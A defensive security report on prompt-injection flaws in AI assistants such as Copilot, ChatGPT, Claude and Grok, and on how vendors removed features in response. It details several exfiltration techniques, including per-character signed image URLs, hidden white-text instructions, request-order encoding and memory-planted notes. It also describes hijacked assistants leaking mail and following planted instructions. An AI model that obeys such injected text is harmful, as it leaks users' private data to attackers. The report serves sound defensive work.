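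Critics doubted that a ban would last. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called it a futile attempt to police technology that had already spread throughout companies. Javvad Malik of the security-training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are rarely sustainable and recommended assessing each AI service. Gartner had also suggested assessing the services behind the browsers, but two executives interviewed by TechNewsWorld considered this impractical because vendors don't let customers inspect those services. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser protection, recommended limiting the sites an AI browser can reach and scanning what it downloads.

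Research since then supports much of Gartner's concern. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data even when one is embedded in the other. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examines seven browsers with assistants. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, reports that four of the browsers gave attackers ways around the policy. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a full attack on Atlas and found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. In their example, a malicious page embedded in a harmless one contains instructions for the assistant to include the embedded content in its summary and paste the result into a form, which sends it to the attacker.

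Firefox AI Mode, the least risky browser tested, also had the fewest abilities. Kohlbrenner concluded that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", and was particularly concerned about browsers that hold a user's logins. One complete attack shows that the barrier between websites can fail, but not how often such attacks would work.

By June 2026, the emphasis at Gartner's conference had moved towards recovery. Leigh McMullen, another Gartner analyst, argued for "resilience, not prevention", and said that limiting the impact of an attack can be as good for a business as preventing it. Gartner was describing cyberattacks in general, and the argument works for an outage that ends after an hour. But a company can't make a contract confidential again after a competitor has read it.

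Gartner's advice still makes sense for browsers in which employees are logged in to sensitive systems, but it is too broad to apply to every use. OpenAI recommends running Atlas's agent logged out whenever a task doesn't need an account, and a company could allow only logged-out use. The assistant could then compare public prices without access to anyone's mailbox.

### When removal makes things worse

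Employees who lose a feature may find it elsewhere. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, told TechNewsWorld that people try AI browsers at home and then bring the habit to work through personal devices and synchronised settings. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, based on a survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers, reports widespread use of unapproved AI tools. The survey makes this objection to removal plausible, but it is weak evidence of what a ban causes, because Okta sells products for managing AI access and every worker surveyed already used AI.

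Removing a feature can increase the number of hijacks if employees switch to less secure private assistants. Suppose one malicious email reaches all 10,000 employees and hijacks the company's assistant 0.1% of the time, causing ten hijacks. If the company removes the feature and 500 employees connect their work mail to private assistants that the same email hijacks 5% of the time, there are 25 hijacks, and the company has no logs of them. At these illustrative rates, removal causes more hijacks than it prevents once more than 200 employees switch. A company that removes a feature should therefore offer a safe substitute at the same time, such as drafts in place of automatic sending, and block private assistants from connecting to its mail server.

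Attackers may also switch to another route. If the company stops displaying images, they can use links, and if it removes links too, they can have the assistant open a web page. The company therefore has good reason to trace every route before removing anything. Closing the easiest route still helps. For example, a link usually needs a click, so an attacker who can no longer use images will reach fewer people. The benefit is smaller when the remaining routes are just as easy, which the company can check by rerunning its test attacks with the feature switched off.

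Removing a feature can also remove protection. Anthropic examined coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic used a model to grade the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect which users chose each mode. Still, if a company turned off auto mode because the automated reviewer makes mistakes, it could end up relying on people who make more mistakes.

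If the mail assistant's summary links to the original messages, an employee can check a strange invoice before paying it. Removing all links would make that harder. The company could instead keep these links and have ordinary code build each one from the message's internal identifier, so that neither the model nor an attacker can choose the address.

### Four features of the mail assistant

A stranger can attack any of these four features with one email, so attack frequency doesn't help much in choosing between them. The table lists the answers that are useful for that choice.

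| | Image display | Mail to new recipients | Inbox summaries | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely harm | A leak without a click | A leaked file | A misdirected payment | False notes that last for months |
| Can code block it? | Yes | Partly | Not within the summary | Yes, if the software tracks where text came from |
| Is the harm bounded? | No | Only with limits on files and volume | Yes, with separate checks on payments | Only if notes expire |
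| What do users lose without it? | Little | Some time | The main reason for having the assistant | Some convenience |
| Verdict | Remove | Limit | Keep and harden | Limit, or remove if tracking is impossible |

The company should block outside images in the assistant's answers for everyone. These images are decorative, and lists of permitted domains have failed too often to justify maintaining one for them. The block also has to cover messages that the assistant sends to the employee's own inbox. Employees can still open pictures in the original email, where their mail program's usual protections apply.

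For email to new recipients, the assistant should save a draft instead of sending the message, and code should block confidential attachments. Removing the feature completely would cost nearly as much as the expected loss if 1% of attacks succeed, and far more than the expected loss if 0.1% succeed. The company should still remove the sending tool for the few people, such as those preparing a merger, who handle files for which any leak would be disastrous. OpenAI similarly reserves its strictest settings for users at higher risk.

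Inbox summaries are worth keeping even though no code can guarantee they are true. Hardening the feature and summarizing each message separately should reduce the damage, but payments need protection outside the assistant. If accounts staff always confirm new bank details by phoning a number already on file, a false invoice item in a summary wastes their time but doesn't cause them to send money. A company that can't enforce such a check should leave invoices out of the summaries.

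Memory needs the most care because the attack and the harm can be months apart. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab found that instructions planted in memory files can be used to attack both current and future sessions, though results differed between systems and models. In the browser study, some assistants mixed information from different websites, probably while compressing their notes. The University of Washington gives the example of a Reddit page containing an instruction to post the user's bank number on the assistant's next visit. The assistant might refuse at the time but obey later, when its notes no longer show that a stranger wrote the instruction.

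The mail assistant should therefore save only what the employee has typed, word for word and with the date, and delete each note after a fixed period. It should never save text from an email or a web page on its own initiative, or a summary that mixes such text with the employee's words. If the vendor's software can't keep the employee's words separate from outside text, the company should switch memory off and let employees keep standing instructions in a file that the assistant can read but not change.

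## Removing a feature: how it is done and what it achieved

The company has decided to stop its mail assistant from displaying outside images for any user, and to remove the sending tool for the few high-risk users who handle the most sensitive files.

A company can also turn a feature off by default. This protects everyone who never changes the setting, but an attacker may persuade a user to change it. The company can instead turn the feature off only while private data is present, as with the one-way switch in Meta's guideline. When Anthropic released a web-fetching tool for developers in September 2025, its documentation recommended using it only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data, as Willison noted. This advice has the same aim, but it protects users only if the developer writes code to enforce it.

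### Images in GitHub Copilot Chat

GitHub's Copilot Chat answers programmers' questions about their code. In 2024, GitHub stopped its VS Code version from displaying images from untrusted domains, because an image's address can carry private data to an attacker. In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Willison called the flaw "the same vulnerability we see time and time again" and listed five earlier products that had it.

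The version on GitHub's website also accepted images only from GitHub's domains. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how one of the company's researchers got around this restriction in June 2025. Programmers put outside images in their project pages, so GitHub runs a proxy called Camo that fetches them and serves them from a GitHub address. GitHub adds a cryptographic signature to each address. An attacker can't forge the signature, so a hijacked Copilot can't add stolen text to an address and have Camo fetch it.

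The researcher had GitHub sign one image address in advance for every letter and symbol, so the attack needed no new addresses. The researcher then put the whole set in a hidden comment on a proposed code change. When another programmer asked Copilot about the change, Copilot followed instructions in the comment to write out private text as a row of images, one for each character. Camo fetched the images in order from the researcher's server, so the researcher could read the text from the server's log. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the programmer saw nothing unusual.

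In one demonstration, Copilot leaked the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. In another, it searched the victim's code for a cloud-service key and leaked the result. The vulnerability has a severity rating of 9.6 out of 10.

GitHub stopped displaying images in Copilot Chat altogether and reported the flaw fixed as of 14 August 2025. An attacker could have evaded a narrower repair, such as a limit on the number of images per answer, by spreading the theft over several answers. Users lost images in the answers of a tool that deals mainly with text and code, but the fix doesn't depend on predicting new tricks with image addresses, because the browser no longer requests images for its answers.

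Removing images could not stop the other attacks that Legit Security demonstrated. The same hidden comments made Copilot recommend a malicious software package and offer a link that leaked private code when the user clicked it.

### Links in Microsoft Copilot's diagrams

Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw diagrams from Mermaid, a text notation for flowcharts. Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) reports how the security researcher Adam Logue used such a diagram to steal email. Logue hid instructions in a spreadsheet as white text. When a user asked for a summary, Copilot instead searched the user's recent mail, encoded the results and drew a diagram that looked like a login button with a padlock. The button linked to the attacker's server and the link's address contained the encoded mail, so a user who clicked it to see the "sensitive" document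 sent the mail to the attacker.

Microsoft already filtered outside links in Copilot's answers, but the EchoLeak researchers had bypassed the filter by writing a link in a less common form, and a link inside a diagram was another such form. Logue reported the attack on 15 August 2025, and by September Microsoft had removed interactive links from the diagrams. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Arbitrary Data Exfiltration via Mermaid Diagrams*, daily.dev's summary of Logue's account, describes the change more broadly, as ending interaction with any dynamic content in the diagrams. Users could still see the diagrams and lost only the ability to click on parts of them.

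The removal had few drawbacks and closed the route Logue had found, but Copilot had other routes that the safer diagrams did not block. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes one that the security company Varonis found in Copilot's enterprise search. A single click could expose emails, login codes, meeting details and private files. The attack combined a prompt injection, delivered through the parameters of a web address, with two conventional web flaws.

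### Links that Claude's web tool could follow

Code prevented Claude's web tool from opening addresses the model had made up, but Ayush Paul got around this rule with a site on which each link stood for a letter. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes how the site presented itself as protected against abuse and asked visiting AI assistants to identify their users. Its text said that, because of the tool's limits, Claude would have to find the user's profile one letter at a time. The site showed this text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site would probably have missed it.

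CamoLeak had bypassed GitHub's signatures in the same way. Both companies controlled what an address could contain, so the attackers encoded the information in the order of the requests.

Paul exploited the tool's permission to open links from pages it had previously fetched. Anthropic had disclosed this permission ten months earlier in its documentation for the developers' version, which also warned of a "residual risk". Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and it paid Paul no reward. It then stopped the tool from following links found in the pages it fetches.

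Users can still give Claude a URL or have it search the web, but they can no longer point it at a contents page and have it work through the chapters. The remaining features are much harder to abuse, though Claude's choice of which search results to open might still leak a little information.

Developers also need to check what their applications put in a "user message". When the tool launched, it accepted any address in such a message, and Willison pointed out that many applications paste untrusted content there. An address from a stranger's email could therefore count as one the user had supplied. Anthropic also let developers limit the tool to a list of domains, although it is hard to find domains that can't be used to collect data.

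### What Lockdown Mode switches off

GitHub, Microsoft and Anthropic each removed one capability after someone showed how to abuse it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes a group of capabilities in advance, but only for people who choose it or whose administrator assigns it. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 for its enterprise, education, healthcare and teachers' plans, and began extending it to personal and self-serve business accounts on 4 June.

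OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists what changes:

| Capability | What Lockdown Mode does | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stops live requests | Reading stored copies of pages, which may be old or missing |
| Images | Stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web, and may stop it from showing images in ordinary answers | Uploading and generating images |
| Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources | Disables it | Ordinary questions and answers |
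| Agent mode, which operates a remote browser | Disables it | Ordinary questions and answers |
| Canvas, a workspace for documents and code | Stops users from giving its code network access | Canvas without network access |
| File downloads | Stops ChatGPT from downloading files to analyse | Analysing files that the user uploads |

These losses would be serious for someone who uses ChatGPT to research current events, but minor for someone who mostly analyses uploaded contracts. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, acknowledged the losses in a post quoted by Willison (2026), but argued that they are worth accepting for people at elevated risk.

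The mode leaves memory, file uploads and conversation sharing unchanged. An injection can still reach the model in a protected chat and could cause it to save a false note to memory. Owners of personal and self-serve business accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, and the note might then influence that chat, which would have live web access.

In company-managed workspaces, an administrator assigns Lockdown Mode through a role. If another role grants a capability that the Lockdown Mode role restricts, the restriction still applies. This is safer for the merger team using the mail assistant, because only an administrator can lift the restriction, so an attacker can't persuade a team member to do it.

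### Connected apps, Codex and risk labels

For personal and self-serve business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and also blocks changes to connected apps that conflict with its protections. ChatGPT's personal finance feature and its shopping agents stop working. In managed workspaces the mode doesn't disable every app automatically, so administrators have to choose what to allow. OpenAI sorts the choices into two levels of risk:

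- High risk, and not recommended, covers any use of an untrusted app. It also covers changes made through a trusted app if the administrator can't confirm that an attacker won't see the result.
- Medium risk covers reading from trusted apps, searching an index of company documents that administrators manage, and making changes that only trusted people can see.

No level of access is low-risk, because even an app that only reads data can supply the private data an attacker wants, and another feature may then leak it.

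The main test is who can see the effect of an action. Suppose the merger team's assistant can add calendar entries. If only the team can see the calendar, the risk is medium. If entries can include invitations to outsiders, the company should treat the risk as high, because the assistant can send them any text it puts in an invitation. An administrator who looks only at the app's name would rate both cases the same.

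Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, so an executive who turns it on and then gives Codex the same confidential files isn't protected there. Codex has its own internet access setting, where developers can choose the permitted domains and types of web request. A company that relies on Lockdown Mode has to restrict Codex separately for the same people.

That setting carries one of OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels, which also appear in ChatGPT and the Atlas browser. Beside the label, the Codex settings page explains what the access changes, what risks it may bring and when it is appropriate. The feature stays available, and the decision to use it is left to the user, who may know how sensitive the data is but is unlikely to know how often attacks succeed. OpenAI gives no attack success rate or other threshold for dropping a label, so a company can't treat a label's removal as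 a test result.

### The popup that Lockdown Mode missed

In February 2026, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode and also added a preview feature to ChatGPT that turns web page code into a working page inside the chat. Markus Brinsa points out in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (2026) that Lockdown Mode's listed restrictions did not include this feature. An attacker could influence the code in a preview through a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a custom version of ChatGPT.

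OpenAI ran each preview inside two nested frames that kept the page away from ChatGPT's cookies and stored data, and asked the user before the page contacted an outside server. But the frames' permissions allowed popups to open and escape these restrictions, so OpenAI replaced the page's function for opening windows with one that asked for approval. Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point found that a page could recover the original function by creating another frame inside itself. Popups opened from that frame bypassed both the preview's restrictions and Lockdown Mode.

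In the older desktop app, ChatGPT Classic, the popup opened without a click. According to Duggan, a malicious custom version of ChatGPT could send the entire chat history to an attacker while the user was talking to it. In a web browser, the user first had to click inside the preview. The popup could also show a fake ChatGPT update containing malware, and Check Point found a way to sign users out and show them a false login page.

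OpenAI removed both popup permissions on 18 September 2026. Check Point retested the attack, found it no longer worked, and published the details on 5 November. Its report describes no criminal use of the flaw. The flaw may have existed for up to seven months, though nobody outside OpenAI knows when the company set the permissions.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) quotes Check Point's conclusion that such controls "are only as strong as the wider application environment around them". This is true but too general to be very useful to someone who has to list the exfiltration routes. The bypass supports two more specific conclusions.

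OpenAI calls Lockdown Mode deterministic, which may well be true of each restriction on its list, but the list could still be incomplete. OpenAI's help page mentions the possibility of "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", and any feature the vendor adds later could send data out in a way the list doesn't cover. In Lockdown Mode, it would be safer to block every feature until someone has shown that the feature can't send data out.

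OpenAI also put its restriction in the wrong place, because the approval prompt was part of a page whose code the attacker could write. The repair moved the restriction to the browser, which enforces the frame's permissions. Users lost only popups from previewed pages.

Parameter Labs' attack on the same previews used shared chats and became public a week before Check Point's. Two escapes from one component make it hard to give the strong guarantees that OpenAI's test requires, yet the published list of restrictions still doesn't mention previews. Brinsa argues that customers who accept a narrower product are entitled to a restriction that covers everywhere their data can go. Turning off previews would be a small additional loss for the people the mode is meant for.

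### Log4j, where a restriction lasted three days

The removals in AI assistants are recent, but older software provides a longer record of what happens after a feature is removed. Log4j is a free library, maintained by the Apache Software Foundation, that Java programs use to write their logs. It had a feature that replaced certain expressions in logged text with values fetched from elsewhere. One type of expression made the library contact a server named in the text, which could return code for the program to run. Anyone who could get such an expression into a log, for example by typing it as a username, might take over the machine. The flaw became public in December 2021 under the name Log4Shell.

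The Log4j vulnerability resembles prompt injection because the program treated a stranger's text as an instruction. Unlike a language model, Log4j could stop doing this completely.

Apache first tried restricting the feature in version 2.15.0, announced on 10 December. That version no longer expanded expressions in log messages by default and limited the remaining server lookups to the local machine. Researchers soon found configurations in which an attacker's text could still trigger a lookup. They also bypassed the local-machine limit, because the code that checked an address and the code that connected to it could interpret the address differently. Microsoft's link filter failed against EchoLeak for a related reason.

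On 13 December Apache released version 2.16.0, which removed the expansion of expressions in messages and disabled the server lookups by default. Two more releases that month fixed other flaws, one that could crash a program and one that an attacker could exploit only by changing the program's configuration. Neither flaw made the original attack possible again. Few programs had needed the feature, so most users would not notice its removal.

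The removal protected only the companies that installed the update. Two years later, the security company Veracode scanned about 38,000 applications and found that 2.8% still used versions vulnerable to Log4Shell. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI corrected ChatGPT's previews on its own servers, so the change reached everyone at once.

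### Office macros, where attackers moved on

Macros are small programs inside Office documents, and for years criminals emailed documents containing malicious ones. Office blocked macros by default but showed a button that let the user run them, so the criminals included instructions to press it. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Word, Excel and three other programs would block macros in files from the internet and no longer offer the button. Microsoft still let companies allow macros from trusted places, because many companies use them for ordinary business processes. It paused the change in July after customers complained, and resumed it later that month with clearer instructions.

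Proofpoint, an email-security company, found that the number of campaigns using macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number using container files (such as disc images and compressed archives) and Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. Most of this shift happened before the new default reached most users, so criminals were probably reacting to the announcement and to an earlier restriction on an old type of Excel macro.

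Attackers used disc images because Office recognised files from the internet by a mark that Windows attached to each download, and files inside a disc image didn't receive it. Attackers later turned to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, which let them embed a malicious file in a page of notes. Proofpoint saw six such campaigns in December 2022 and more than 50 in January 2023. Microsoft then blocked dangerous types of embedded file in OneNote too.

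Removing macros largely ended attacks that used them, but attackers still sent malware by email. The change could still have reduced the number of victims if the attackers' new methods worked less often, but a count of campaigns doesn't measure that.

Attackers could make the same kind of switch against the mail assistant. If the company removes images and then counts only leaks through images, the removal will look completely effective even if data leaks another way. The company needs to count leaks of any kind.

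### A removal procedure for the mail assistant

Suppose the company is now ready to remove outside images from the assistant's answers.

1. **Enforce the removal on the server.** The server should build each answer from a short list of permitted elements, such as paragraphs, headings and tables, and discard everything else before any app receives it. A filter that searches for images to delete may miss an unusual notation, as Microsoft's did with links. Telling the model not to produce images is no protection, because a hijacked model may ignore the instruction. A switch in the app is little better, since employees with an older version wouldn't have it. If a vendor runs the assistant, the company should ask where the vendor enforces the setting and whether users can reverse it.

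2. **Search for every equivalent route.** The company should look for anything that can contact an outside address, whatever the feature is called. For the mail assistant, that includes diagrams, page previews, drafts, messages to the employee's own inbox and notifications on a phone. Other programs count as well, because a chat program may fetch a preview of any link that an employee pastes into it. The company should repeat the search whenever it or the vendor adds a feature, and keep the new feature off until the search is complete.

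3. **Retest the product.** Testers should repeat the original attack in the web, desktop and phone versions, because a leak that takes a click in one may take none in another. They should then tell attackers exactly what the company has removed and ask them to find another way to get the same data out. If an outside researcher reported the flaw, that researcher should try again, as Check Point did. The tests also need ordinary requests, to show whether the removal has broken something that employees rely on. The company should keep the original attack in its automatic tests, so that an update can't restore the images unnoticed.

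4. **Tell users what has changed.** The notice should say what has gone, why, and what to do instead, which here is to open the original email. An employee who thinks the missing pictures are a fault may look for a workaround or another assistant. Where an answer would have contained an image, the server can put a fixed line of text. It should not put a link to the image there, because the attacker may have chosen the address.

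5. **State the conditions for restoring the feature.** The company should write these down when it removes the images, before anyone starts asking for them back. It might allow images again if they are stored on its own server, if ordinary code chooses their addresses and if displaying them sends no request to an outsider. That last condition has to cover the order of requests as well as their content, since CamoLeak needed only the order. The conditions should also name who decides and require the tests in step 3 to be run again. A better score for the model on an injection benchmark shouldn't be enough, because the company removed the images so that their safety would no longer depend on the model.

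## Responding when a flaw is found after release

A company can plan a permanent removal over several weeks, but it has much less time to respond to a flaw found after release. For example, a researcher may report that one email can make the mail assistant send an employee's messages to a stranger, and engineers may estimate that a proper repair will take 60 days. The company then has to decide, before it fully understands the flaw, whether to leave the feature running or switch it off until the repair is ready. When Superhuman's assistant leaked mail through an online form, the company switched off the affected features on the next working day.

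### From the first report to the repair

Suppose the flaw is in the mail assistant's tool for opening web pages, which still runs in the same session as the employee's mail. Hidden text in an email makes the assistant add part of the inbox to the end of an address on the attacker's server, then open that address. The company could respond as follows.

1. Save the logs before routine deletion removes them, then reproduce the attack on a copy of the live product. One failed attempt proves little. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.95^20).
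2. Trace the path and list who is exposed. This means everyone who has had the feature since the flaw first existed, which may be long before the report arrived.
3. Decide within hours whether to switch the feature off. If the attack needs no click and the harm is permanent, the company should switch it off first and restore it if the analysis turns out better than expected.
4. Revoke credentials. The assistant's own access to connected services is the obvious part. The company should also replace any password, key or login-free download link that an attacker could have read in an exposed mailbox.
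5. Stop the assistant from saving new notes, then clear the memory.
6. Repair the component that made the leak possible. Blocking the reported email would only stop that email.
7. Test variants, with the same checks as after a permanent removal. The instructions might now arrive through a shared file or a link instead of an email.
8. Tell users what an attacker could have read, during which period, and what they should do now. The company shouldn't wait for proof of theft, because its logs may be unable to provide any.

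### Clearing the assistant's memory

Most companies know how to do the fourth step, but doing so does not address the fifth. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a set of flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. In one, a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page made it save the attacker's instructions to memory. The user saw an ordinary summary. In one demonstration, a planted note made Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as harmless.

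Changing the password, ending every session and re-enrolling the device did not remove the note. It had no expiry date, and saving it produced no log entry that security software would flag. The user had to find it in the memory settings and delete it by hand, and Varonis expects that most people never will.

The company should clean up the planted notes centrally instead of leaving the work to 10,000 employees. It should first remove the malicious email from every mailbox, or the next summary may plant the note again. It should then copy the stored notes for investigators and delete every note that didn't come from something the employee typed. If the software never recorded where notes came from, the company has to delete every note saved since the flaw first existed. Someone should then list the notes left in storage directly, because an assistant still influenced by a planted note can't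 be trusted to report it. Planted text may also survive in documents and drafts that the assistant wrote and can read again.

### How long Microsoft's repairs took

Microsoft's Copilot products offer the best record of how long such repairs take. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal that began with one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot ran as if the user had typed it. A safeguard removed private data from the web addresses Copilot opened, but only on the first request, so the prompt told Copilot to do everything twice. The attacker's server answered each request with a new instruction based on the data it had already received, even after the user closed the chat.

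SearchLeak used the same kind of link against the enterprise search in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's software converted any image in an answer into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. Taler found that the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it requested the image before this conversion happened. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of permitted domains, and Bing fetched the attacker's address with the stolen text in it.

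CoSnitch again began with a link to Copilot Personal. A second, undocumented setting in the link made the prompt run without the user pressing Enter. The researchers learned about this setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run on its own.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), presented on 3 December 2026, describes three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They come from Cato AI Labs, the team that found EchoLeak under its earlier name, Aim Labs. Each attack begins with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three ways the attacks could send data out. Copilot could put data in the address of an image that Bing then fetched, save a document containing a link that Microsoft's own servers later opened, or run code that got around the network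 block on its code environment.

The table combines these accounts with Red Hot Cyber's exact dates for Reprompt. Cato reported the three ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the table shows their repair times as ranges.

| Flaw | What the victim did | Reported | Fixed | Days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Clicked a link | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 |
| CoSnitch (data theft) | Clicked a link | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230 to 260 |
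| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | No date given | June 2026 | – |
| ReLeak, code environment | Asked a question | July or August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 |
| ReLeak, saved documents | Asked a question | July or August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 |
| ReLeak, images through Bing | Asked a question | July or August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 |

Of the five flaws with known dates, Microsoft repaired only one in under 60 days, so a company that plans for a 60-day repair should also plan for a longer one. Microsoft repaired the zero-click flaws faster than the ones that needed a click. That is the right priority, but five cases are too few to show that Microsoft generally works this way.

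Severity scores are a poor guide to urgency at this stage. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft called SearchLeak critical even though it scored 6.5 out of 10, a medium rating, because the attack needed a click. Antipov's *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026) reports that the score for ReLeak's code flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. A company that sorts its reports by score could have delayed its response to either flaw.

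### The same parts, used again

These flaws affected the same product, and both used Bing to send data out. Microsoft fixed the first, SearchLeak, in June 2026. Within weeks, Cato reported that Bing would still fetch an attacker's address, and this time the attack needed no click. Microsoft seems to have blocked one route to Bing's image service without stopping the service from forwarding data.

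Microsoft received the CoSnitch report in December 2025, before it finished fixing Reprompt in January. For 217 days after that fix, an attacker could still use a link to make Copilot Personal run a prompt.

Other researchers found weak points in the same places. Knight (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, reports that Rubrik Zero Labs used one Word document to break out of Copilot's isolated environment into Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. That was in August, the same month Cato finished reporting its own flaws, including the one in the code environment. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another way to send data out, using a style sheet that made the page request a font from an outside server. The page's rules for loading fonts were looser than its rules for loading other content.

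The attention Copilot gets from researchers could explain why they find more flaws in it than in most assistants, but not why Bing forwarded stolen data twice. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. This is a little harsh, because Microsoft closed every route that researchers reported, and two of ReLeak's three routes depended on Copilot's ability to write files and run code. But each repair protected users only from the combination that someone had already demonstrated.

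When a second flaw uses the same component as the first, the company should change what that component can do. In the Bing case, this would mean preventing answers from loading images from any address the model has written, regardless of the domain.

### Grok, where the description came before the repair

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes the attack that got past Grok's filters by encrypting its instructions. Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI in June 2026. It still worked on 19 August, and Adversa AI published its account the next day without the working attack text. The success rate of a related attack on Google's Gemini had fallen sharply since June, though that attack made Gemini write content it normally refuses and didn't steal data.

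By 19 August, xAI had had the report for only 50 to 79 days. Four of the five Copilot flaws with known dates were still open at 79 days, so the lack of a fix by then does not show that xAI was slower than Microsoft. More importantly, anyone could now read how to attack xAI's assistant while it was still vulnerable, whereas Microsoft had fixed the Copilot flaws before their details became public. The 19 August description left out some of the attack text, but a skilled attacker could probably rebuild it.

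Adversa AI published its findings so that defenders could add their own protections. It recommends blocking tool calls whose details come from fetched or decrypted content, and watching for the whole sequence of steps instead of any single suspicious text. Companies that use Grok through their own software can add these protections, while ordinary users can't but could stop asking Grok to summarise unfamiliar web pages.

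For the mail assistant, publication would be a reason to reconsider at once any decision to leave the feature running.

### What is known of real attacks

Criminals attack assistants that are already in use. In June 2026, attackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to some of Instagram's largest accounts, according to Creative Collaboration's *This Copilot vulnerability could expose emails, 2FA codes, and other sensitive data* (2026). As described, the attackers manipulated the assistant directly, so the case provides little evidence about instructions hidden in a victim's email. The phishing emails that Barracuda found are closer to the attack the mail assistant faces, because they contained hidden text for the assistant that summarises the inbox. They are evidence of attempts, but they don't show how often anyone lost money.

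The Copilot flaws, by contrast, are known only from demonstrations. Malwarebytes' *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used Reprompt in a real attack. Microsoft reported the same for SearchLeak, as did Varonis for CoSnitch and Cato for ReLeak.

The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that few occurred if thefts are hard to detect. If each theft has a 10% chance of being discovered, independently of the others, finding none rules out 29 or more thefts at 95% confidence. With a 1% chance, it rules out only 299 or more. These percentages are illustrative, but two attacks on Copilot suggest that the real chance is low. In a Reprompt attack, the first prompt did not show what Copilot would later send. In CoSnitch, the request that carried the stolen data looked like a request for any other page Copilot might open.

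A large campaign would probably have come to light through misused passwords or extortion, so the lack of reports is fair evidence against one, but weak evidence against a few thefts aimed at particular companies. Varonis and Cato can't search Microsoft's servers, so their statements mean little more than that they haven't learned of any victims. Microsoft could search its records for SearchLeak's unusual requests to Bing, which would make its answer much stronger, but The Next Web does not report how Microsoft checked.

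The absence of reported attacks so far is also weak evidence that none will occur in the next 60 days. According to Antipov, Cato found its three attacks with the help of AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can use the same method, so a company can't assume that a flaw will stay secret while it works on the repair.

### What the logs have to record

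Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), written for forensic investigators, recommends matching three events: the arrival of the outside email, the employee's legitimate request, and the request that left the company. To connect these events, the mail assistant's logs would need the following records.

| Record | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|
| Every email, file, page and note that entered the model's input | Which one contained the instructions |
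| The employee's request | Whether the employee asked for what happened next |
| Every search and tool call, with its full details | What the attacker could have read |
| The answer as the browser received it, piece by piece | Which images and links were briefly active |
| Every outbound request, with the full address | What left, and where it went |
| Every change to memory, with the source of the text | Which notes to delete |

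The fourth record is easy to overlook. In SearchLeak, the finished answer showed the image only as harmless text, so in a saved copy the safeguard would have appeared to work.

Investigators need to search widely for outbound requests. In ReLeak's attack through saved documents, Antipov reports that Microsoft's servers sent the data out between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. An investigator who checked only the employee's browser during the chat would miss these requests. Each saved document therefore needs an identifier that links it to the conversation that produced it.

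Companies also need to keep logs long enough to cover the time a flaw was open. CoSnitch stayed open for at least 230 days after Varonis reported it, and attackers might have known about it earlier. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days could not have examined most of that period. Keeping logs longer also creates a risk, because they contain private mail and the attackers' instructions. Few people should have access to them, and if the company uses an AI assistant to analyse them, that assistant should have no access to other private data and no way to send anything out.

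### What a customer can switch off

A company that buys its assistant can do much less. For ReLeak, its options would have depended on where the outgoing request started. The employee's browser requested the image from Bing, so a company could have blocked that part of Bing on its own network. The other two attacks sent data directly from Microsoft's servers, where a customer's network equipment can't detect or block anything. To stop those, the company would have had to switch Copilot off, unless it had a setting to prevent Copilot from writing files or running code.

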